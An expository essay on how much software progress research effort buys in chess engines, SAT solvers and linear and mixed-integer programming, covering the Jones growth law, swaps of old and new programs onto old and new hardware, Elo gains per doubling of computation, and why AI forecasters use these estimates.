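# Returns to Research Effort in Chess Engines, SAT Solvers and Linear Programming

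## The question and how returns to research are measured

People have been improving three kinds of computer programs, chess engines, SAT solvers and linear programming (LP) codes, for decades on problems that hardly change. A chess engine chooses moves. A SAT solver determines whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. An LP code finds the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints. Many old versions of these programs survive, along with old collections of test problems, so researchers can measure how much better the newer versions are. In some cases they can also count the people who made the improvements, or the experiments those people ran.

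These records bear on an old question in the economics of innovation, which is how much progress a given increase in research effort produces. Economists have mostly asked it about whole economies, microchips, crops and medicines. Forecasters of artificial intelligence now ask it about software, because the answer affects whether AI systems that do AI research would speed up their own progress.

### Three problems

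A chess engine looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies. In a small example, White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The engine scores the final positions, with higher scores better for White. After A, Black's replies lead to scores of 3 and 1. Black will pick the 1, so A is worth 1. After B, the first reply leads to −2. The engine can stop there because Black already has a reply that makes B worse than A, whatever the other reply leads to. The engine has found the best move after scoring three positions instead of four.

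That saving is small, but it compounds with depth. If every position has 35 legal moves, a search six moves deep (counting both sides' moves) ends in about 1.8 billion positions. The same trick, alpha-beta pruning, cuts this to about 86,000 if the engine looks at the best moves first. Much of the work of writing an engine therefore goes into guessing which moves to look at first. Programmers can also make the scoring more accurate, so that the engine plays better moves from the same search.

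A small SAT formula might have three variables and three clauses: (x or y), (not-x or y) and (not-y or z). The formula is true only if every clause has at least one true part. A solver could try all eight ways to assign true and false, but the number of assignments doubles with every variable, and at 100 variables there are about 10^30, too many to try. The solver could instead start by setting y to false. The clause (x or y) then forces x to be true, and (not-x or y) forces x to be false, which is a contradiction. Only the choice of y caused it, so the solver can record a new constraint, "y is true", and skip all four assignments in which y is false. The last clause then forces z to be true, and the formula is true whatever x is. Modern solvers use this method, called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL).

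A simple linear programming problem involves a workshop that earns 3 on each table and 2 on each chair. Each item uses one of the workshop's four sheets of wood, and each table also takes two of its five hours of machine time. If it makes x tables and y chairs, the workshop wants to maximise 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4 and 2x ≤ 5, with x and y at least zero. The permitted points form a region with four corners, and at least one corner always gives the maximum profit. The simplex method, the oldest of the standard algorithms, starts at (0, 0) with a profit of 0, then moves along edges to (2.5, 0) with 7.5 and (2.5, 1.5) with 10.5. It stops there because no neighbouring corner gives a higher profit.

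In mixed-integer programming (MILP), some variables must be whole numbers, as they must here because half a table is useless. The best whole-number plan is two tables and two chairs, for a profit of 10. Rounding 2.5 tables up to three would exceed the limit on machine time. The best plan no longer has to be at a corner, and a MILP solver commonly solves a long series of ordinary linear programs to find it.

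### Progress on the same computer

A 2020 program on a 2020 computer beats a 2000 program on a 2000 computer because both the program and the computer have improved. Isolating the effect of work on the program requires holding the computer fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, defined algorithmic progress in its announcement *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* as "better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware". The report itself, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), estimated that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware.

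Solver developers measure improvement in seconds or problems solved, and chess programmers use Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. The efficiency factor, written A, makes these improvements comparable. It is the amount of computation an older program needs to reach a result, divided by the amount a newer program needs to reach the same result. If the old solver takes 600 seconds on a problem and the new one takes 60 on the same machine, A is 10. For chess engines, A is how many times less thinking time the new engine needs to play as well as the old one.

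The doubling time is the average time A takes to double. If A grows by a factor of F over t years, the doubling time is t / log₂(F), so an eightfold gain in six years is a doubling every two years. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods that supplies much of the statistics in this field, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) convert a ninefold gain in LP over twenty years into a doubling time of 6.3 years. This is slow for computer science. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reviewed measurements across the discipline and found that they often amount to a doubling every one to two years.

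One weakness of the factor is that it depends on the size of the problem. Replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n·log₂(n) gives a gain of about 100-fold for a thousand items and about 50,000-fold for a million. The factor also varies from one problem to the next, so any single value of A is an average that depends on which test problems were chosen.

Fields with good measurements may also progress unusually fast. Hernandez and Brown (2020) note in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that Grace suggested treating her estimates as optimistic, partly because problems with good measures are likely to progress faster and fast progress draws attention. Generalising from one field has misled people before. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from processors "in many areas",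 but the data behind this conclusion came from linear solvers, as Sherry and Thompson (2021) point out in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*.

### The Jones law

To connect progress with effort, most researchers use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, for example 20 percent a year. On the right, I is research input, the effort that goes into improving the programs. One might measure it by the number of researchers, published authors or tests run. The constant θ only sets the scale, and the parameters of interest are the two exponents.

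The exponent λ determines how much the growth rate rises when more people work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice the researchers produce twice the growth rate. At λ = 0.5, they produce only 1.4 times the growth rate, because they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. At λ = 0, effort would make no difference. The exponent β determines how much harder improvements become as A rises. At β = 0, a given team can sustain the same growth rate indefinitely. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate a given team can achieve. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the first effect "stepping-on-toes" and the second "fishing-out".

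What matters over the long run is their ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. Suppose that input grows at a steady rate g_I and efficiency at a steady rate g_A. The left side of the law is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, and the decline in A^(−β) has to cancel the rise in I^λ:

β·g_A = λ·g_I, and therefore g_A = r·g_I

Efficiency is then proportional to I^r, and each doubling of input multiplies efficiency by 2^r. At r = 0.8, that is a factor of about 1.74. Sixteen times the input yields a program about nine times as efficient, and doubling efficiency takes about 2.4 times the input. If a field doubles its workforce every five years, its programs double in efficiency every six and a quarter years.

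Solving the same equation for r gives the naive estimate, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. This estimate is popular because it needs hardly any data, but it is exact only in steady growth. Outside steady growth, a change in input takes time to have its full effect on efficiency. If a team doubles in size overnight and then grows as before, progress speeds up and then slows towards its old rate, and efficiency eventually becomes 1.74 times as high as it would otherwise have been.

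Computer chips show why r is more informative than research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that the density of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014 while research effort rose by a factor of 18. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) puts β for chips at about 0.2 if λ is 1, so r is about 5. Density doubled roughly 22 times while research effort doubled a little over four times. For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues report an r of about 0.32, using data from Bloom and colleagues. Research productivity fell in both cases, but r is about fifteen times higher for chips.

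### Why a slowdown is not yet exhaustion

Most fields cannot keep growing for ever, so it matters what the law implies when effort stops rising. Erdil and colleagues solve the equation exactly. Between times t₁ and t₂,

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β·θ·∫ I^λ dt

The integral on the right is accumulated research, discounted for duplication. If research input is constant, the integral and A^β each grow by a fixed amount every year. For any β above zero, this means that the percentage growth rate of A falls over time.

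Suppose λ = 0.8 and β = 1, so r = 0.8, and efficiency first doubles after two years. If research input stays constant, efficiency rises each year by half its initial value. The table compares this with a field that increases its research input enough to keep doubling efficiency every two years.

| Efficiency factor | Year reached with constant input | Year reached with growing input | Growing input at that point (start = 1) |
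|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 14 | 6 | 13 |
| 16 | 30 | 8 | 32 |

With constant input, the doublings take 2, 4, 8 and 16 years. In general, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. λ, β and r have the same values in every row and both scenarios, which differ only in how many people work on the programs. Someone who looked only at the programs' speed would probably conclude, wrongly, that the field had few improvements left to find.

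So one cannot diagnose exhaustion from a slowdown alone. One needs the input series as well, and a prediction to hold the slowdown against.

### What the patterns would look like in data

Based on the exact solution, we can plot A^β against accumulated research instead of calendar time, using values of λ and β estimated from the early years. If the law holds with fixed constants, the points fall on a straight line apart from noise, whether effort rose, fell or stayed constant.

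If the exponent is stable, the data fall on a straight line, and one value of r fits periods with very different levels of effort. A case is convincing only if effort departed from its earlier trend, as when a project suddenly gained volunteers or a company disbanded a team. If input and efficiency both grew at constant rates, the naive estimate gives a value of r but does not test the law, because any two growth rates have a ratio. Such a record also cannot separate λ from β, since λ = 0.8 and β = 1 give the same steady growth as λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5.

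Under exhaustion, the line bends downwards because progress per unit of effort falls well below what the earlier r predicts. In the constant-input example, efficiency should reach 11 by year 20, so an efficiency of 5 with the same team still at work would be evidence of exhaustion. In some fields, a limit of this kind has been proved mathematically. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) cites surveys in which around half of the problems already had asymptotically optimal algorithms, meaning that no exact method can beat them by more than a constant factor as problems grow. Programmers can still reduce the constant factor for these problems.

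A bad measure of input can also bend the plot. Erdil and colleagues point out that one could count only the people on leading chess engine projects, or all researchers worldwide who work on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, so it gives a lower r for the same engines. If the count includes more and more people who are not improving the programs, measured effort rises while real effort does not, and the plot bends as if ideas had run out. Causation may also run the other way, since people may leave a field because it has stopped looking promising.

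A burst would appear as a step in the line, where a new method brings a short, large gain beyond what the growth of effort explains. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, measures such steps by the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. It found one jump in its series of the best chess program at the end of each year, a gain in 2008 worth four years of the previous trend. Part of that jump came from new hardware in the contest, so identifying a burst requires holding the computer fixed. Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, had a clearer burst in 2020, when its developers adopted a small neural network for scoring positions.

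If a new method raises performance without making later improvements easier to find, the law predicts slower growth after the step. At β = 1, a sudden fourfold gain cuts the growth rate to a quarter at unchanged effort. If growth instead continues at the old rate or faster, the method has also made later improvements easier to find, and constants fitted to the years before it will underestimate growth in the years after.

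Averages over long periods hide these patterns. A field that improved ninefold in one year and then stood still for nineteen has the same twenty-year average as one that made the same total gain in small monthly steps. This can mislead people measuring progress in AI. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute 72 percent of the measured gains in training language models (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 computing budgets) to a single change, from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer. Separating the patterns therefore requires dated measurements from before and after a new method. As Erdil and colleagues observe, the law has three unknown constants, so determining them takes at least four measurements of A, even without noise. Few fields other than chess have records that good.

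### Why forecasters of AI care about r

In the cases so far, people supply the research input, and their number does not depend on how good the program is. An AI system that does AI research would break this separation. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software and that the stock of computers stays fixed. A doubling of efficiency then lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same machines, so input is proportional to efficiency: I = cA, for some constant c. Put this into the Jones law:

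(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ·A^(−β)·(cA)^λ = θ·c^λ·A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the same derivation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) explains the threshold as whether a doubling of research effort produces enough progress to bring about the next doubling.

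Each doubling of A now takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, that is 1.15 times as long, so progress slows, but much less than with a constant human team, for which each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long, so if the first takes two years, the infinite series of doublings takes about fifteen and a half years. Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point. He doubts that anyone in the field takes such an infinity literally. The model will stop matching reality before then, and Chan and colleagues add that physical limits must eventually push r below 1.

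The derivation also assumes that thinking is the only input to research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cautions that research may also need computing power for experiments, and that the simple model overstates the case for acceleration if better software does little to reduce that need.

The threshold of r = 1 has no special meaning for a program that does not improve itself, such as a chess engine or a SAT solver. Chips had an r of about 5, but their progress did not accelerate, because denser chips did not produce more chip researchers. Forecasters use r from these software fields as a stand-in for r in AI research. The central estimates range from about 0.8 for Stockfish to about 3.5 for SAT solvers, so the forecasters' results depend heavily on which field they choose.

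## Old and new programs exchanged between machines

Researchers have tried to separate the effects of better software and faster hardware in SAT, linear programming and chess by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old machines. If the new program on the old machine gets the better result, that indicates software contributed more than hardware. The comparison is difficult because many old programs no longer run and many new ones do not fit on old machines.

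### SAT solvers

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2021) compares a team of old solvers on a new computer with a team of new solvers on an old one. The old team was three solvers from 2003, run on a computer bought in 2019 with a 2.6 GHz Intel Xeon processor. The new team was three solvers from 2016 to 2019, run on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999. Every solver tried the same 200 formulas, with 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each. The paper also reports results for the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one.

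| Solver | Year | Formulas solved on the 1999 computer | Formulas solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusat | 2003 | 38 | 71 |
| siege_v3 | 2003 | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift | 2003 | 43 | 105 |
| Virtual best of these three | | 53 | 134 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 72 | 187 |
| Virtual best of these three | | 124 | 198 |

A virtual best solver is an imaginary solver that uses, for each formula, whichever of the real solvers was fastest.

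Each team's best solver, Forklift on the new computer and Glucose on the old one, solved 105 formulas. The team averages were almost equal, at 91 and 92. Hardware had a small lead when comparing the virtual best solvers, with 134 formulas for the old solvers on the new computer and 124 for the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Their case is slightly stronger because Glucose is only 13 years newer than Forklift, while the computers are 20 years apart.

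However, the experiment counts solved formulas, which does not measure how many times faster the solvers became. A solver that becomes ten times faster will solve many more formulas if many of those it used to fail on needed between 900 and 9,000 seconds, but hardly any more if they needed weeks. The two teams also may not have solved the same 105 formulas. Later authors converted the tie into a doubling time, which requires a further assumption about how much faster the hardware became.

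The credit also cannot be divided cleanly between software and hardware, because each made the other more useful. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written solvers that represent different periods, all in one style and without tricks for particular processors. One uses DPLL, the standard method before CDCL. DPLL backs up after a dead end without recording a new constraint. Knuth's DPLL solver solved six formulas on the old computer and six on the new one, despite twenty years of hardware improvements. His CDCL solver solved 30 on the old computer and 98 on the new one.

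Some new software loses its advantage over older software on old hardware. MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race, a competition between solvers, but on the 1999 computer it solved 72 formulas, while MiniSat, a solver from 2008, solved 83. On the 2019 computer, MapleSat19 solved 187 and MiniSat solved 173. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they suspected that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it for modern processors, which have large caches of very fast memory.

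The outcome also depends on the choice of formulas and solvers. An older collection of formulas was too easy, since Glucose solved almost all of them in under a second each, and some recent formulas were too large for the old computer. The researchers therefore chose formulas from competitions in 2009 and 2012. Several early solvers had to be left out because GRASP had a bug in its formula reader, zChaff gave nine wrong answers, and others survived only as files that no longer ran. The rules also limited the new computer to 512 megabytes of its 128 gigabytes of memory and to a single processor core.

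### Linear and mixed-integer programming

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) measured a speed factor for LP and MILP by timing commercial codes from about 2001 and about 2020 on the same modern desktop computer. The old codes were CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK. The new ones were later versions of the same three, plus Gurobi and COPT. On a single problem, the fastest leading code could be up to 1,000 times faster than the slowest, and which code was fastest varied from problem to problem. The researchers therefore compared the virtual best solver of each period, meaning the fastest code from that period on each problem.

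The new virtual best solver was about 9 times faster on LP problems and about 50 times faster on MILP problems. These averages cover the 56 of 60 LP problems and 105 of 339 MILP problems that both old and new codes solved within 24 hours. They are geometric means, which average the speedups on a logarithmic scale so that a few very large gains do not dominate.

The new codes do not run on the 32-bit computers of 2001, so Koch and colleagues measured hardware progress by running old code on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and the modern desktop. In one test, CPLEX 7 solved 33 LP problems with the barrier method, which moves through the interior of the permitted region instead of along its edges. The modern computer was 21 times faster on average, with speedups ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times.

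The other hardware test used network simplex, a version of the simplex method for problems about flows through networks. CPLEX 7 and CPLEX 12 took the same number of steps on every problem and ran equally fast on the same machine, so the researchers could treat this part of the software as unchanged. The modern computer was about 20 times faster than the old one, but its speed halved when a memory-intensive program kept its other cores busy. The hardware speedup therefore also depends on the workload. The modern computer's clock rate was only four or five times higher, and the rest of the gain came from changes such as faster memory and processors that do more in each cycle.

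Hardware became 20 times faster over about two decades, which is a doubling every 4.6 years. By the same calculation, MILP codes doubled in speed every 3.5 years and LP codes every 6.3 years, so software improved faster than hardware in MILP but more slowly in LP. Multiplying the hardware and software factors gives a combined gain of about 180 for LP and 1,000 for MILP. This assumes that new computers speed up new codes as much as old ones. Knuth's SAT solvers are a reason to doubt that assumption in general, and nobody could test it here.

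Speedups vary widely around the averages, especially in MILP. A MILP code typically splits a problem into many smaller ones, called nodes, and solves a linear program at each. On a problem called bell5, the old codes on the old computer needed 687,056 nodes and 411 seconds. The new codes on a new computer needed 915 nodes and 0.03 seconds, which is 13,700 times faster. On another problem, nw04, both generations of software took about two seconds on the same machine, so there was no software gain. Most new MILP techniques reduce the number of nodes, and they help a great deal only on problems with the right structure.

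Running times also depend on chance. Reordering a problem's constraints makes no mathematical difference, but it can change how a MILP code searches and greatly alter its running time. When Koch and colleagues shuffled each problem ten times, the number of nodes varied about half as much for the new codes on a single thread as for the old ones.

The largest potential distortion comes from problems that the old codes could not solve. Researchers who compare solvers usually count an unsolved problem as solved at the time limit. On the 240 problems of MIPLIB 2017, a standard public collection, this convention gives the same software a speed-up of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Another convention also multiplies the time for an unsolved problem by a penalty. A penalty of 100 raises the 24-hour figure to 8,125.

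To avoid this, Koch and colleagues calculated the factor of 50 only from problems that both generations of code solved and reported the others separately. The old codes failed to solve 149 of the 240 problems within a day on a modern computer. The new codes solved those 149 in a geometric mean of 104 seconds. The factor of 50 therefore leaves out the problems on which MILP software improved most, and the researchers consider it a considerable underestimate.

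Other choices inflate the factors. The researchers dropped problems that were too quick to time accurately, and easy problems tend to have the smallest speed-ups. Problems also tend to enter a public collection because they are hard for the codes available at the time, which leaves more room for improvement. Developers then tune their codes on those collections, so the newer codes have an advantage on them that they may not have elsewhere. For LP, where the old codes could eventually solve every test problem given enough memory, Koch and colleagues think the selection probably favours the new codes. The factor of 9 may therefore be somewhat too high for ordinary LP problems.

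The ninefold LP speedup compares the fastest option in 2001 with the fastest in 2020. Often the same algorithm in the same code had not sped up at all. Some of the gain came from software that exploits newer hardware. The new codes could use eight processor cores, while the old ones mostly used one, and the move to 64-bit software made much larger problems possible. No code could solve one LP problem with 29 million variables when it became public in 2008. CPLEX solved it in 139 days in 2009, and by about 2021 modern codes needed 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores. Much of this progress would have been useless on a 2001 desktop, which had one core and too little memory for such a problem.

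### Two matches between chess engines

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would divide the improvement of chess engines into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. For example, a technique for discarding weak moves might take more time than it saves in a shallow search but save a lot of time in a deep one. It would have helped little on the slower computers of 1995, even though it looks like a large improvement on a computer from 2020.

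Christiano proposed two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on a computer from its own time, and the experimenter reduces the new engine's computation until the two play equally well. The size of the reduction measures the improvement on the task the old engine was designed for. In the second, the new engine runs on a computer from its own time, and the old engine receives more computation until it catches up. The increase reflects both the same improvement and the adaptation to bigger computers. He expected the usual measures of software progress to fall somewhere between the two results.

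Forecasters need to know the difference because the simple model of AI systems that improve AI software holds the stock of computers fixed, so software gains that appear only on bigger computers would not speed up the research. The first match avoids this problem, but it probably understates what programmers could achieve, because few still work on making engines play well on tiny computers.

Christiano also wanted to exclude knowledge that programmers had produced with large computers, such as libraries of opening moves, tables of solved endgames and scoring rules learned from millions of games. An old engine's programmers lacked the computing power to produce it, so counting it would overstate the returns to human research. Endgame tables matter little. In the test results on Stockfish's *Useful data* page, tables covering up to six pieces added 14 to 17 Elo points to versions 6 to 11 and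 under 3 points to version 15. Learned scoring rules, such as the NNUE network that Stockfish's developers adopted in 2020, matter far more.

The LessWrong forum contributor hippke had already run something close to the first match. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine without a neural network, could search. With about as much computation as a 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994 could supply, Stockfish 8 still played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion of that time. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997, used 480 special chess chips.

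The 2020 experiment estimated that Stockfish 8 needed a 1994 computer to match Kasparov, but that date was too early. The experiment had used general ratings of processor speed to match computation to calendar years. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (hippke, 2021) instead used measured speeds of Stockfish 8 on old processors, which moved the date to 1997. Ordinary engines on the personal computers of their day reached that level only around 2006, so better software was worth about ten years of hardware. The match between computation and years could still be wrong by a factor of a few. Nobody had rewritten Stockfish to suit the old processors, so it was probably weaker than it could have been.

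Engines with larger neural networks do worse in such a test. hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which is built around such a network, needed the computation of a 200 MHz Pentium to reach about 3,000 Elo, twice as much as Stockfish 8 needed. The network would not run on some old machines.

Christiano used hippke's data to estimate the result of the first match for Fritz, the engine that won the world computer championship in 1995. He estimated that a team with modern algorithms could have won that championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, and that a team with the old software on modern hardware could have spent well over 1,000 times less on computing. He used Stockfish 8 because later versions also depend on the computation used to train a network. A factor of 50 over the 21 years from 1995 to 2016 is a doubling every 3.7 years, which is close to the rate for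 MILP codes but far smaller than the hardware gain over the period.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) could not use the Fritz of the 1990s for the second match because it lacks the interface that modern testing tools require, so Rebel 6, one of the strongest engines of its day, replaced it. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish on the same modern computer. Any sufficiently large difference in strength could produce a score of zero, so the match gave no factor. Christiano concluded that, in practice, old algorithms cannot be scaled up to modern performance at all, and that software therefore looks much more important in this direction.

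As a substitute, hippke paired two versions of Stockfish, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times more computation to play as well as the newer one (uncertainty range 30 to 35). Software efficiency therefore doubled every 1.6 years, more than twice as fast as in the comparison with Fritz. Good desktop processors became only about 8 times faster over the same period. The two software rates are compatible because they cover different periods and very different levels of play, and only the later one includes the neural network. All of these games were short, at 30 seconds or less per game.

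An informal test from 2026 gave an even larger factor. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, Kovaci gave Houdini 6, a leading engine of about 2018 without a neural network, 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. Stockfish 18 had a hundredth of that, 9 seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, and still won the match by 65.5 to 34.5. Kovaci reports that in a follow-up against twenty modern engines, Houdini again had 100 times as much time as its opponents and scored 299.5 points in its first 600 games, so a factor of 100 roughly balanced it against the field as a whole. According to another member of the forum, Houdini 6 was derived from Stockfish. If that is right, the match against Stockfish 18 is close to a comparison between an older and a newer Stockfish.

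### What a doubling of computation is worth

The factors differ so much partly because extra computation helps an engine less and less. A lead of D Elo points predicts a score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 14 points predicts a score of 52 percent, and a lead of 335 predicts 87 percent.

The same hippke experiment measured this decline by having Stockfish 8 play against itself with half the computation, then repeating the halving for a total of twelve halvings. The results vary irregularly from one halving to the next, so the table below averages them in groups of three.

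| Positions searched per move | Average Elo gain per doubling |
|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,000 | 271 |
| 34,000 to 273,000 | 105 |
| 273,000 to 2.2 million | 70 |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 21 |

The doubling from 4,300 positions brought the largest gain, 335 points, and the doubling to 17.5 million brought the smallest, 14 points. Chess programmers often quote about 70 points per doubling, which fits only part of the range.

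The general decline is beyond doubt, but the lowest figures are uncertain. The steps with the most computation used only 100 games each, and chance can easily move a result from so few games by 20 points or more. Other tests found larger gains. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, on the site of the Rebel chess program, Stockfish 9 gained 109 points when its time doubled from 15 to 30 seconds for 40 moves. The gain fell to 83 points for a doubling from one minute to two, and to 45 points for a doubling from 20 minutes to 40. The last figure also comes from only 100 games.

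The gain depends on both the engine and the amount of computation. In October 2021, rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* compared eleven engines, each playing against a copy of itself with twice the time. Four of them appear below, with the average thinking time per move at the top.

| Engine | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
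| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

Stockfish 14 and Komodo Dragon, the two strongest engines of the time, gained the least. Fruit, a much weaker engine rated around 2,700, gained more than 110 points from every doubling, and the gain hardly declined from one doubling to the next. Stockfish 11, the last major version without a neural network, gained more than twice as much as Stockfish 14.

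Draws explain part of the decline. When Stockfish 14 played against itself, with one second per move for one side and two for the other, 84 percent of the games were draws. An engine that draws that often cannot score far above 50 percent, however rarely it loses. In the other games, the side with more time won about five for each loss. For Fruit, which drew only 39 percent of its games, the ratio was under four to one. By this measure, doubling the time helped Stockfish 14 at least as much as Fruit, although the ratio for Stockfish rests on few losses. Adam Hair, in a forum discussion of *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, likewise found that the gain per doubling falls much less if one leaves out the draws.

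Draws make Elo a poor unit for comparing progress at different levels. The efficiency factor avoids this particular problem, because the experimenter changes the thinking time until the match is even, and an even match is even under any rating formula. But the factor has a problem of its own. If a new engine leads by D points, and each doubling of time is worth e points to the old engine, then the old engine needs D/e doublings to catch up, so

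A = 2^(D/e)

With a lead of 100 points, A is 2 if a doubling is worth 100 points and 16 if it is worth 25. The same improvement in Elo is therefore a much larger improvement in efficiency when both engines already search a great deal. (In practice e falls as the old engine receives more time, so one has to use an average value.)

Stockfish's developers played version 17 against version 14 in fast games of 10 seconds per side and longer games of 60 seconds, with a small amount of time added for each move. With equal time, version 17 led by 165 rating points in the fast games and 164 in the longer ones. Version 14 needed about 6 times as much time as version 17 to match it in the fast games and about 16 times as much in the longer ones, because each doubling of its time gained it an average of about 64 points in the fast games and 41 in the longer ones. The factor of 16 is an extrapolation,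 since the developers gave version 14 at most 8 times as much time in the longer games, and it still lost.

The Stockfish project advertised a speed gain of "at least 6 times" for version 17 over version 14. That is accurate, but results from the longer games imply about one and a half times as many doublings of efficiency over the same years as the advertised figure does. The choice of starting positions mattered much less than the length of the games. With more balanced openings, version 17's lead in the fast games fell from 165 points to 108, but the time factor stayed between 5 and 7.

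The same effect probably accounts for much of the difference between Christiano's two matches. At 1995 levels, a modest amount of extra computation made up for a large difference in Elo, so better software reduced the computation needed by a factor of only about 50. At modern levels, extra computation adds few points, and an old engine might need a vast amount to make up the same difference. A chess efficiency factor therefore means little without knowing how much computation the engines used when they were evenly matched. Two estimates of r from the same engines could differ widely just because one researcher used faster games.

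### Timing and effort

A swap of this kind can show the total gain between two dates, for a particular set of problems and amount of computation, but not whether the gain came steadily or in one jump. Extrapolating the average backwards would also be a mistake, since earlier studies that Koch and colleagues cite found a roughly thousandfold gain in LP algorithms before 2001.

Solvers from intermediate years can help show when the gains came. Fichte and colleagues ran several more SAT solvers on their 2019 computer, using the same 200 formulas. zChaff, from 2001, solved 62, a 2004 version of siege solved 116, MiniSat, from 2008, solved 173, and a 2013 version of Lingeling solved 186. None of the solvers from 2016 and 2019 solved more than 188. The small gains after 2008 don't establish that progress slowed, because a solver that already handled 173 of the 200 formulas could add at most 27,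 however fast it became. On the old computer, where more formulas remained unsolved, the best count rose from 83 for MiniSat to 105 for Glucose. Harder problems or the actual solving times are needed to tell whether progress slowed.

The experiments contain even less information about effort. The ninefold gain in LP is 3.2 doublings of efficiency. The naive estimate of r would be about 1.1 if research input doubled three times over the same two decades, and about 0.5 if it doubled six times. These estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold that interests AI forecasters, and the running times are consistent with both. Christiano seems to have noticed that data on effort were missing, and alongside the prize for the matches he offered $100 to $1,000 for a plausible estimate of how much people had invested in chess engines over the years.

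## SAT solvers since 1992 on one machine

Researchers ran three decades of competition-winning SAT solvers on the same kind of computer to see when the gains came. They wanted to answer a claim that SAT solving had not had a major breakthrough since the early 2000s.

### How the solvers changed

Boehm1, which won the first SAT competition in 1992, used DPLL, a plain backtracking search. DPLL records nothing about the contradictions it finds, so the solver could run into the same one again in thousands of other branches. Developers of DPLL solvers worked mainly on rules for choosing the next variable, and these rules took a long time to compute.

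João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced CDCL in the solver Grasp in the mid-1990s. Grasp learned a clause from each contradiction and could jump back over several choices at once if they had not contributed to the contradiction.

Chaff, from 2001, made CDCL much faster. Most of a SAT solver's running time goes to working out which variables its choices force. A clause can only force a variable once all its other parts are false, so Chaff watches two parts of each clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. In a clause with fifty parts, most changes then require no work. Chaff also keeps an activity score for each variable, which rises when the variable appears in a newly learned clause, and branches on the most active variables. The score takes little computation to update, and it keeps the search in the part of the formula that is producing contradictions.

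The 2005 winner combined MiniSat, a compact CDCL solver, with SatELite, a preprocessor that shrinks the formula before the search starts. For example, SatELite can replace (x or a) and (not-x or b) with the single clause (a or b), because a or b must be true whatever the value of x. The search then has one fewer variable. PrecoSAT, the 2009 winner, repeated such simplifications during the search, a technique known as inprocessing. The clauses learned so far make new simplifications possible, which saves further work.

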